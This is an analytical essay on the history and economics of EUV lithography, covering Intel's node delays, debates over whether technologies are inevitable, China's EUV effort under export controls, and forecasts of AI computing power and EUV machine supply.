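The trouble was clearest in Intel's schedule. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) lists the year each node entered production. From 1999 to 2011, Intel introduced a new node every two years. The "14 nanometre" node took three years and arrived in 2014. Intel planned the "10 nanometre" node for 2016, then postponed mass production repeatedly, finally to 2019.

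Intel had aimed for 2.7 times the density of the previous node. Over two years, that would have meant doubling density every 17 months, but over five years it meant doubling only every 42 months.

Some features needed as many as six exposures, and each extra step could ruin the chip. Intel's CEO, Brian Krzanich, told analysts in 2018 that the low yields were tied to "not having EUV", according to DVHardware. But he also admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. Intel had aimed for a larger increase in density than other chipmakers, which typically raised it by 1.5 to 2 times per node.

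TSMC's success suggests that the second explanation matters more. Its first "7 nanometre" process didn't use EUV either, and despite the names, that process was broadly comparable to Intel's "10 nanometre" one. VerWey mentions Intel's decision to use cobalt for some of its wiring as another possible cause, though Intel has never explained its problems in detail. The lack of EUV made an ambitious target much harder to hit, but it didn't cause a five-year gap at every chipmaker.

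Buyers may have lost more through prices. For decades each node had cut the cost of a transistor to about 0.7 of its previous level. In 2014 the chip entrepreneur Zvi Or-Bach argued that this had stopped at "28 nanometre", which went into mass production around 2012. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google confirmed this at a conference in 2023, finding that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. If it had kept falling at the old rate for five more generations, a transistor would cost about a sixth as much. (The yearly fall that Mack estimated came mostly before the stall.)

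Or-Bach's company develops an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the timing does fit, because chipmakers began to need double patterning for their finest layers after the "28 nanometre" node. Van den Brink predicted in 2014 that "10 nanometre" would be a node "no one will like" because it saved too little money.

Chipmakers also switched to a more complicated, upright kind of transistor at about the same time, so multiple patterning was not the only new expense. EUV did not bring back the old savings. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a 2026 analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, finds that the cost per transistor stayed roughly flat at the leading edge and is now rising at TSMC's newest nodes, all of which use EUV. An earlier EUV machine might have saved chipmakers some money in the 2010s, but it probably wouldn't have restored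 a 30% saving with every node.

### How much the substitutes prove

The trend in density did not depend on EUV arriving by 2005 or even 2015. This is good evidence against the view that Moore's law depends on one invention at a time. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if EUV had never worked, because the substitutes made EUV less urgent. If immersion lithography had failed in 2004, the industry would have had far more reason to invest in EUV, which might have arrived sooner.

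The substitutes also took work to develop. Immersion needed Lin's campaign, ASML's and Nikon's engineers, and customers willing to test machines that leaked. Multiple patterning needed years of work on etching, deposition and design software. The industry could switch quickly in 2003 because several well-funded groups were already working on the same problem and met regularly to compare results. Chipmakers also had a workable machine in 1978, but they spent four years arguing about it. Effort held steady through the second gap, though it moved from one method to another.

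While EUV was delayed, chipmakers could buy immersion machines suitable for "7 nanometre" chips from either ASML or Nikon, so the industry depended less on ASML during the 2010s than the history of EUV alone would suggest.

However, substitutes can run out. Lin put the practical limit for numerical aperture with water at about 1.37, and machines reached 1.35 in 2007. A higher aperture required denser liquids and new lens materials, which never reached production. Chipmakers were left with multiple patterning, in which each additional step raises costs and lowers yields. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that DUV can be extended to "5 nanometre" chips, but at enormous cost.

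EUV gave chipmakers more workarounds of this kind. TSMC has decided not to use High-NA EUV for its next two nodes, "1.6 nanometre" and "1.4 nanometre", and will use multiple patterning on its existing EUV machines instead. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that two exposures on an older machine, which costs about $180 million, may still be cheaper than one on a High-NA machine, which costs about $380 million. A delay to High-NA would therefore have had little effect on TSMC, but only because people had finished developing the earlier EUV machines.

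## Would someone else have built it? The argument that technologies are inevitable

After Nikon gave up in 2011, ASML was the only company still developing a complete EUV machine. If ASML had stopped too, chipmakers could have kept using DUV for some years. Some writers would say that EUV was still inevitable, because someone else would eventually have finished it.

### The argument and a milder version

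The fullest recent statement of this view comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and they conclude that machines will eventually do all human work whatever anyone decides. Most of their evidence concerns older inventions, though, and if the argument holds for those it should hold for lithography. In outline:

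1. Every invention needs earlier ones, and it appears soon after they are available.
2. Independent people therefore make it at about the same time.
3. Societies that have no contact with one another still end up with the same basic technologies.
4. When a technology brings a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail and can only delay it.
5. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever particular people, companies or governments do.

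Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, defends a milder version of the argument, that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable. Historians list 23 people who made incandescent light bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's version of it wasn't.

Kelly treats Moore's law in the same way. In The Technium, he argues that any society that discovered microcircuits would find that smaller ones work better. The size of its economy and the number of its engineers would determine whether computing power doubled every month or every decade. But Moore's law describes a pace, so on Kelly's own view the law as we know it was not inevitable.

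Historians of technology mostly reject the idea that technologies are inevitable. *Technology and the Production of Difference* explains that they study inventors, entrepreneurs and marketers as well as consumers, and see each device as part of a larger system. But in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi (2005) urged his colleagues to take determinism seriously in the case of chips, because chip density had kept growing exponentially through decades of political and economic change.

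The growth described by Moore's law has been steady, at least as an average over many years, but it can look independent of events because people keep compensating for them. Similarly, a heated room stays at 20 degrees through a cold winter because the boiler works harder. Research effort on chips rose at least eightfold while the growth rate stayed the same, and when the US government stopped paying for EUV, Intel paid instead.

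### Do inventions follow quickly once they are possible?

Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, as a recent example of an invention made soon after it became possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Other inventions took much longer to appear. A writer in Asterisk who placed more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline was surprised by how late the hourglass comes. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, even though the Maya had paved roads.

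Defenders of the premise can answer that something else was missing. Perhaps nobody needed an hourglass, and Mexico had no animals to pull a cart, though Drago replies that people can push one. But this answer could explain any delay, because if a prerequisite is whatever turns out to have been missing, every invention appears soon after its prerequisites by definition.

Whether EUV came soon after its prerequisites depends on what counts as a prerequisite. The idea came within a few years of the first layered mirrors for these wavelengths. But 33 years passed between Hiroo Kinoshita's first image in 1986 and the first phone with an EUV-made chip. For much of that time, the main thing missing was a strong enough light source. If the source counts as a prerequisite, EUV followed it almost at once, since the source reached 250 watts in 2017 and chipmakers could start volume production in 2018.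 But the people working on EUV had to build the source themselves because nobody else was going to supply it, so this prerequisite also depended on their effort.

### How often do people invent the same thing?

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Ten years earlier, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues write that Bell's was the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, but Kelly writes that Gray arrived three hours before Bell.

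The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 such cases and came to regard multiple discovery as the normal pattern and single discovery as the exception that needs explaining. Often a second person was close behind but dropped the work on hearing the news, so no record of the near miss survives. Scientists' own experience supports this view. In a 1974 survey cited by Kelly, 62% of 1,718 American researchers believed that somebody had anticipated their work at least once.

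Kelly also cites a study of patent disputes, in which both sides could show a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. But people only dispute a patent when two of them claim the same invention, so we can learn little from the study about the many inventions that nobody else claimed.

Famous cases of simultaneous invention have the same weakness, because people rarely write about an invention for having had only one inventor. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, looked for actual rates. According to an essay in (Roughly) Daily (2025), he tentatively estimates that 2% to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next decade. If that chance stayed constant, reinvention would take more than 80 years to become more likely than not.

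These rates probably understate how replaceable inventors are, because they leave out people who stopped working on an idea when a rival published first. They also describe the average idea. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. EUV, a new way to print chips, was clearly such an idea to anyone who believed it could work.

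Kelly's most mathematical evidence comes from the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several catalogues into 1,546 cases of multiple discovery. Simonton compared how many discoveries had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare events that happen by chance. If each discovery has μ independent discoverers on average, the share with exactly k of them is:

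**share = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!**

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that luck mostly determines who finds what. But the formula also gives a share for k = 0, the discoveries that nobody makes and that no catalogue can list. If μ is 1, 26% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37% have one, and 37% have none. If μ is 3, only 5% have none. So the same randomness that produces the coincidences also leaves many gaps unless many people are looking.

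It is also hard to say when two people have found the same thing. INSEAD Knowledge describes a dataset of 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that share credit for a discovery, and its creator lets users decide how similar two papers must be to count as twins. That decision matters in cases like Kelly's account of the atomic bomb, in which six teams working in wartime secrecy each derived the formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

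### From the idea to the machine

Kinoshita's group at NTT and groups at Bell Labs and Livermore had the idea for EUV within about three years of each other. The Livermore group drew on Kinoshita's results, so the three were not fully independent. Still, the idea would very probably have emerged without any one of them, which supports the inevitability argument as far as the idea is concerned.

The argument is weaker for the later stages of invention. The inventor Danny Hillis described invention to Kelly as a funnel. Perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, and a tenth of them see how it might work. A tenth of those go through the practical details, and a tenth of those get a device to run reliably. Usually one of the remaining ten gets the world to adopt the invention.

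Kelly concludes that someone was certain to make the light bulb succeed, even if the odds against its being Edison were 10,000 to one. That may be fair for light bulbs, because several rivals had working bulbs and one of them could have taken Edison's place. One firm also ended up alone in EUV, but its rivals Canon and Nikon had dropped out before they had a machine to sell, so neither was close to replacing it.

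In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes Andy Grove, the head of Intel, as claiming in 1998 that every feasible technology will arrive, because newcomers will build whatever established companies do not. By then, Intel had been paying for EUV research for six years. It had spent months looking for partners after the government withdrew, but no newcomer offered to do the research instead.

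The transistor had a similar history in France. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. France was putting its research money into nuclear power rather than its telephone system, so Westinghouse saw no local market and closed the laboratory. This is good evidence that the transistor would have been invented without Bell Labs, but also that inventing it was not enough to create a semiconductor industry.

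Kelly distinguishes two senses in which an invention can be inevitable. The first is that somebody will eventually build a single example, which The Technium calls trivial because tinkerers will sooner or later build almost anything. The second is that the invention will be widely adopted. Kinoshita's 1986 image was enough for the first sense, but Moore's law depended on wide adoption.

Still, someone else might have been able to finish. ASML's lead gave other companies a reason not to try. If ASML had quit in 2011, its engineers and those of Zeiss and Cymer would have been looking for work, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC would have had a strong reason to pay someone to hire them. A successor would probably have finished several years later than ASML did, and perhaps a decade later if the teams had scattered first. This is a guess, but anyone who argues that a technology was inevitable needs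 to estimate when it would otherwise have arrived.

### Societies without contact

When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, taxes, a nobility and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer from such parallels with Europe that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Kelly and a statistician tried to measure the effect using the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. The order in which the innovations appeared had a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding the Americas lowered the correlation to 0.85.

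The order is very similar, but the list contains only innovations that all three regions made, so it cannot show how often a region lacked an innovation. The Americas had 22 of the 53. Part of the order is also unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. And a correlation of order ignores dates, so two regions could match perfectly even if one was 3,000 years behind the other.

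The premise of independent invention hardly applies to chips. Japanese and American researchers read one another's papers and attended the same meetings, and everyone sold into the same world market. If they developed similar machines, contact between them may explain the similarity just as well as technological necessity does.

### How much the path matters

Economists speak of path dependence when early events go on shaping a technology after the reasons for them have gone. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In the account that *Perspectives on Path Dependence* gives, designers arranged the keys to slow typists down, because fast typing made the mechanical parts jam. Computers have no such parts, but they still have the keyboard. (Other economists doubt that it is much slower than the alternatives.)

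Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that path dependence is probably strong. New technologies are largely combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Just 1,000 components can be combined in threes in about 166 million ways. Researchers explore these combinations haphazardly, and whichever technology gets an early lead attracts more money and people, which extends the lead.

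Clancy also gives reasons why different histories might produce similar technologies. Most combinations may be useless, and the useful ones may be few enough that different paths lead to the same ones. Researchers can discover the same regularities of nature from many directions. Inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and skip what is clearly hopeless. Clancy concludes that another history would probably change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds would tend to turn up eventually.

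EUV fits this quite well. A much shorter wavelength was attractive because it allows smaller features, and several laboratories were working on short-wavelength methods in the 1990s. Much else could have gone differently. The consortium's engineers at first ranked tin plasma last among six light sources. The US government kept Japanese toolmakers out of the consortium, which may be one reason the only supplier today is Dutch. The success of water immersion in the 2000s made EUV less urgent.

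Some of these moments mattered far more than others. In 1996 and 1997, a few people at Intel decided whether about 200 American researchers would stay together. Hardly any decision in 2018 could have changed as much, because by then the machines worked and customers were ordering them. Averaging over all decisions would make individuals look unimportant, even though they were important in some months.

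### Attempts to stop a technology

Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but explain that coal, oil and gas can substitute for it. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and countries acquired them despite efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

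Human cloning is a difficult case for the argument that technologies are inevitable. Karpf quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who announced in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Nobody is known to have cloned a human. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage, and that one generation is too short a test. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any technology people give up can be said to lack a decisive advantage.

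The export controls on lithography are a better test because the technology's advantage is not disputed. From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. In 2022 the United States widened the controls to cover other advanced chipmaking equipment, including some DUV machines.

### China's second attempt

Chinese chipmakers first turned to multiple patterning. SMIC, the largest of them, uses it to make "7 nanometre" chips on DUV machines, as Xataka's *ASML advierte* reports.

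Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs many of China's most advanced chips, is also trying to get more out of the transistors it can make. One of its methods folds circuits together to shorten the paths that signals take. Huawei hopes that its methods will match the density of a "1.4 nanometre" process by 2031. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

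A Reuters investigation made China's EUV programme public in December 2025. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises what people familiar with the project said. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype that fills almost a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the institutes and companies involved, under a six-year national programme. The official target is to make chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

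The team included former ASML engineers. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) reports signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan, about €700,000. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his new group in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The engineers also took parts from older ASML machines and bought used Nikon and Canon components, some at online auctions. The mirrors, which Zeiss does not sell to China, are the hardest part to replace. An institute in Changchun has passed EUV light through its own optical system, but the system is still much less accurate than Zeiss's.

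By late 2026 the programme had made visible progress, mostly in older kinds of lithography. In July a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). ASML shipped its first such machine for volume production twenty years earlier. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

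Two start-ups have shown EUV light sources. Langdao Silex exhibited its 15-watt prototype in October 2026 without switching it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* adds that the company seems to have measured the 15 watts at the plasma. ASML counts only the light that reaches the rest of the machine, so the comparable figure would be lower. EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million in November for a source that collects light with many small mirrors and uses solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide ones. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports the founder's claim that the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop resists.

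Forecasts of China's progress in EUV differ widely, partly because they concern different things. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history as a guide and expect commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Machine EUV* that the head of Zeiss put China about 15 years behind on EUV. According to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that the lack of EUV left Chinese chip technology 10 to 15 years behind. Zeiss and ASML both have an interest in reassuring investors that no rival is near.

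ASML's history gives a rough check on the 2028 target. The American consortium finished its prototype in 2001, researchers made full-size test chips in 2008, and products followed in 2019. At the same pace, a prototype from early 2025 would lead to test chips in about 2032 and products in about 2043. Meeting the target would mean going from prototype to test chips in three years instead of seven. A team that knows where the first one went wrong could conceivably do that, but EUV projects have often missed their target dates.

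### Did the controls work?

The controls come fairly close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because foreign governments imposed them for their own reasons, not because Chinese engineers were ready. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines and had little reason to pay for worse ones. SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker founded in 2002, still describes itself as the only Chinese company that regularly mass-produces even the simpler machines that work without water, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. The national programme, the bonuses and the prototype came after the controls.

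Fouquet accepts the connection. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) quotes him as telling investors that losing access gives Chinese firms "a lot more motivation", but that they would still have a very long way to go. He has a commercial reason to oppose tighter controls, since China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's system sales. But the sequence of events supports both him and Barnett and colleagues, because a ban on something valuable made people work harder to get it.

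It gives less support to the idea that a delay hardly matters. At the classic rate of one doubling every two years, 10 to 15 years is five to seven and a half doublings, or a 32-fold to 180-fold difference in density. Leading chips no longer improve that fast, so the real gap is smaller. But a country that wants to compete in computing now would still be much worse off getting the same machine in 2040 than in 2026.

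### Why copying is a weaker test than inventing

China's programme looks like a rerun of EUV's history with other people in charge, but the second team starts with most of the answers.

A country trying to build an EUV machine today already knows that EUV works. American chipmakers compared several methods in 1997 and did not rank EUV first. Suppose there are five candidates, only one works, and a country can try only one at a time, for ten years each. Choosing blindly, it would need three attempts on average, or 30 years. A country that already knows the right one needs ten. It also knows other things that nobody could have promised investors in 1997: tin is the best fuel, a first laser pulse should flatten the droplet, and chipmakers will pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the finished machine.

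The Chinese team also has people who learned their skills at ASML and parts made by ASML's suppliers. If ASML had given up, neither those skills nor those parts would exist in the same form. The Shenzhen prototype is therefore partly a product of ASML's effort, so it can't show that the effort was unnecessary.

We would therefore learn much more about inevitability from a Chinese failure than from a Chinese success. If China is selling EUV machines in the early 2030s, we will know that a rich state can repeat the achievement without ASML's cooperation, and that losing ASML would no longer mean losing EUV for long. But we will not know whether anyone would have paid for EUV development in 1997 without Intel. If China still has no commercial machine in 2045, despite having the money, the engineers and a working model to copy, that would be evidence against inevitability and would suggest that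 the skill lies largely in organisations that are hard to copy. Low and colleagues count 5,100 ASML suppliers and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine.

### Other routes to the same resolution

Two American start-ups are trying to build machines that print patterns as fine as EUV's by a different method. If either succeeded, that would be better evidence that EUV's makers were replaceable.

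xLight, whose executive chairman is the former Intel head Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending electrons from a particle accelerator through a row of magnets. One such source could feed several lithography machines. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department provisionally agreed to put up to $150 million into a prototype. At that point xLight had a design but had not shown a working source. Even if it succeeds, its light will go into ASML's machines, so it would replace the part of EUV that took longest and leave the chip industry dependent on ASML for the rest.

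Substrate, a company in San Francisco, uses an accelerator to make X-rays for its own lithography machine and plans to manufacture chips itself. IBM spent about $1 billion on X-ray lithography before the industry gave it up. In October 2025 Substrate published images of features about 12 nanometres across, as fine as EUV prints in one exposure, but it had not yet made a working chip. The images are evidence of the machine's resolution, but poor resolution was rarely what stopped EUV's earlier rivals.

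## Forecasting computing power when progress depends on effort

No rival is close to selling an EUV machine, so computing power over the next several years depends on how many machines ASML can build and how much money reaches the chipmakers that buy them. Anyone who extrapolates from past growth assumes that both will keep rising, even without saying so. Computing for artificial intelligence (AI) is the best current example, because it has grown very fast and researchers have estimated how much each cause contributed to that growth.

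### Spending, chips and performance per chip

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group updated in November 2026. At that rate the total doubles every nine months. There are two useful ways to split it:

**computing power sold = spending × price-performance**

**computing power sold = number of chips × performance per chip**

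The price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year, so spending contributed a little more than half of the growth in computing power.

The balance has varied a lot from year to year. Adding up the quarterly figures from Epoch AI gives:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in computing power sold |
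|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

In 2024 companies mostly bought many more of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were already on sale in 2023. In 2025 they switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and each dollar bought almost twice as much computing power.

The second split requires chip counts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. Performance per chip therefore rose by about 21%, and the rest of the increase came from making more chips.

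The record is longer for the computers that train leading AI models. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the combined growth. Moore's law explains only part of that share, because chips also got faster for other reasons.

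### How much came from smaller transistors

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a breakdown at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. Over ten years, Nvidia's chips had become about 1,000 times as fast at running trained AI models. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

- Shorter numbers gave a factor of 16. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about a sixteenth of the size.
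- More complex instructions gave 12.5. One instruction now starts a whole block of multiplications, so the chip wastes less energy on fetching and decoding instructions.
- Smaller transistors, from "28 nanometre" to "5 nanometre" chips, gave 2.5.
- Skipping multiplications by zero gave 2.

By this count, smaller transistors supplied about 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That figure is probably too low, because the units that carry out the complex instructions take up space on the chip. Transistor density rose nearly eightfold over the period. Attributing all of that increase to smaller transistors puts their share at about 30%.

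The step from the H100 to Blackwell is a more recent test. TSMC makes both on closely related versions of the same process, as Epoch AI notes, so Blackwell's transistors are hardly any smaller. Yet the first widely sold Blackwell chip delivered 76% more performance per dollar than an H100 at its 2025 price, and the next version delivered 133% more. Nvidia put two large pieces of silicon in each package and redesigned the circuits. Shorter numbers explain little of this gain, because Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers.

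These other sources of progress have limits too. AI chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, which is three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Packaging can put more silicon in one product, but that silicon still comes from wafers that have to be exposed, so packaging raises performance per chip much more than performance per wafer.

### Failed predictions of the end

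One way to forecast is to extend the curve. It has a good record on transistor density, and the experts who named a date for the end of Moore's law have a poor one:

- In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a square centimetre of silicon could hold 10 million to 100 million transistors at most. Intel passed the higher figure in the mid-2000s, and the densest chips now hold more than 100 times as many.
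- In 1997 Moore himself expected chipmakers to reach a fundamental limit around 2017. TSMC has introduced four new nodes since then.
- In 2009 the market research firm iSuppli predicted that the cost of equipment would end Moore's law in 2014.
- In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then at DARPA, advised people to plan for an end in 2020, or perhaps 2022.
- The last edition of the international roadmap, released in 2016, expected transistors to stop shrinking in 2021.

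Density kept rising after all these dates, though more slowly. But iSuppli was partly right, because the cost of a transistor stopped falling at about the time it named. Extrapolation has also failed badly on other measures. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about ten years, but they stalled below 4 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips today run at around 6.

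*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, points out that nobody has seriously tried to slow chip progress in more than 60 years. Governments subsidised the research, and the countries that led it fought no major wars on their own soil. The curve has held while budgets grew and politics were mostly favourable, so its good record is weak evidence of what would happen without those conditions.

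Extrapolations also depend on the years the forecaster chooses. Emberson fitted growth of 3.3-fold a year to sales of AI computing power since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). Epoch AI's newer figure of 2.5-fold a year starts in 2024 and leaves out the rush after ChatGPT's release, when growth was about 6-fold. Over five years, the older rate gives a 390-fold increase and the newer one 98-fold.

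### If research effort froze

The other way to forecast is to model what sustains the curve. Bloom and colleagues' estimates are enough for a simple version, which shows what would happen if research effort stopped growing:

1. The growth rate equals research productivity times effort. With effort fixed, growth slows exactly as fast as productivity falls.
2. In the past, transistor counts rose 35% a year while productivity fell 6.8% a year. Each 1% rise therefore lowered productivity by about 0.19%.
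3. Once growth slows, transistor counts rise less each year, so productivity also falls less each year. If g is the growth rate, it changes by −0.19 × g² a year.

Solving this equation gives:

**g = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068 × t)**

Here t is the number of years since the freeze. The doubling time, 0.69 / g, starts at 2 years and gets about seven weeks longer every year, reaching about 3.3 years after ten years and 4.7 after twenty.

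Freezing effort would slow progress a great deal but would not end it. After ten years, chips would have about 14 times as many transistors as at the start, compared with 33 times if effort had kept growing. After twenty years, they would have about 83 times as many, compared with about 1,100 times. An industry with frozen effort would need 20 years to get as far as one with growing effort would get in less than 13.

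The size of the slowdown depends on how fast effort had been growing before the freeze, which is the 0.068 in the formula. Other assumptions change the result as follows:

| Assumption | Doubling time at the freeze | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, effort had grown 6.8% a year | 2.0 years | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Narrow count of research, 4.8% | 2.0 years | 2.9 | 3.9 |
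| Broad count of research, 7.6% | 2.0 years | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Researchers partly duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.75) | 2.0 years | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Main estimate, but starting from today's slower progress | 4.0 years | 6.7 | 9.4 |

The last row assumes that transistor counts now double every four years, which is only a round figure.

None of these rows includes a physical limit. If transistors can't shrink below a certain size, productivity will fall abruptly near that size, regardless of budget. The formula also leaves out projects too expensive for a frozen budget. Either problem would make the slowdown worse. But effort could keep growing on a fixed payroll if AI systems did some of the research.

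The formula also has no delay between research and results. In practice, chipmakers would keep introducing what they had already developed, so a freeze might hardly show in transistor counts for several years. Someone extending the curve would get no warning.

### How AI forecasts have treated hardware

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years and level off later in the century. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

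Hardware progress in this model depends only on the date, so it would be the same if chip research doubled or stopped. Cotra treated spending as a choice, but expected it to grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is faster than Cotra expected. Cotra's assumption about spending was further off than the one about price-performance, and spending is the input that people can change most quickly.

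More recent forecasts look at supply in more detail. The compute forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. It multiplies 1.65-fold growth in chip production by 1.35-fold growth in performance per chip, and checks production against the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines which of electricity, chips, data or delays inside the computer would stop growth first. Both examine whether factories can keep up, but they still take the improvement of each chip from a trend. That is reasonable for three to five years, because companies have already designed most of those chips, but much weaker for twenty years.

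### How many EUV machines AI needs

In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were scarcer inputs to AI chips than lithography. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and the packaging connects it to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both that year, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic chips.

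Dylan Patel, who runs the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects lithography to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. In an interview in March 2026, he worked out how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for a data centre that uses one gigawatt of electricity:

1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers of "3 nanometre" chips, 6,000 of "5 nanometre" chips and 170,000 of memory.
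2. Each "3 nanometre" wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. One gigawatt a year therefore needs about three and a half machines.

Patel counted 250 to 300 machines already in factories and expected about 700 by 2030. If they all worked on AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

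The third step looks pessimistic. Current machines are rated to expose 220 wafers an hour, and at that rate little more than one machine would be enough. But the rating assumes a low dose of light, and many machines in use are older and slower, so the number of machines needed is probably between that and the third step's estimate. The ceiling for 2030 could then be two or even three times Patel's.

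The supply of EUV machines has also grown faster than Patel expected. He had thought that even very aggressive expansion would bring ASML only slightly above 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, and in July 2026 it put its capacity for the year at around 65 machines with the standard numerical aperture (ASML, 2026). It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110.

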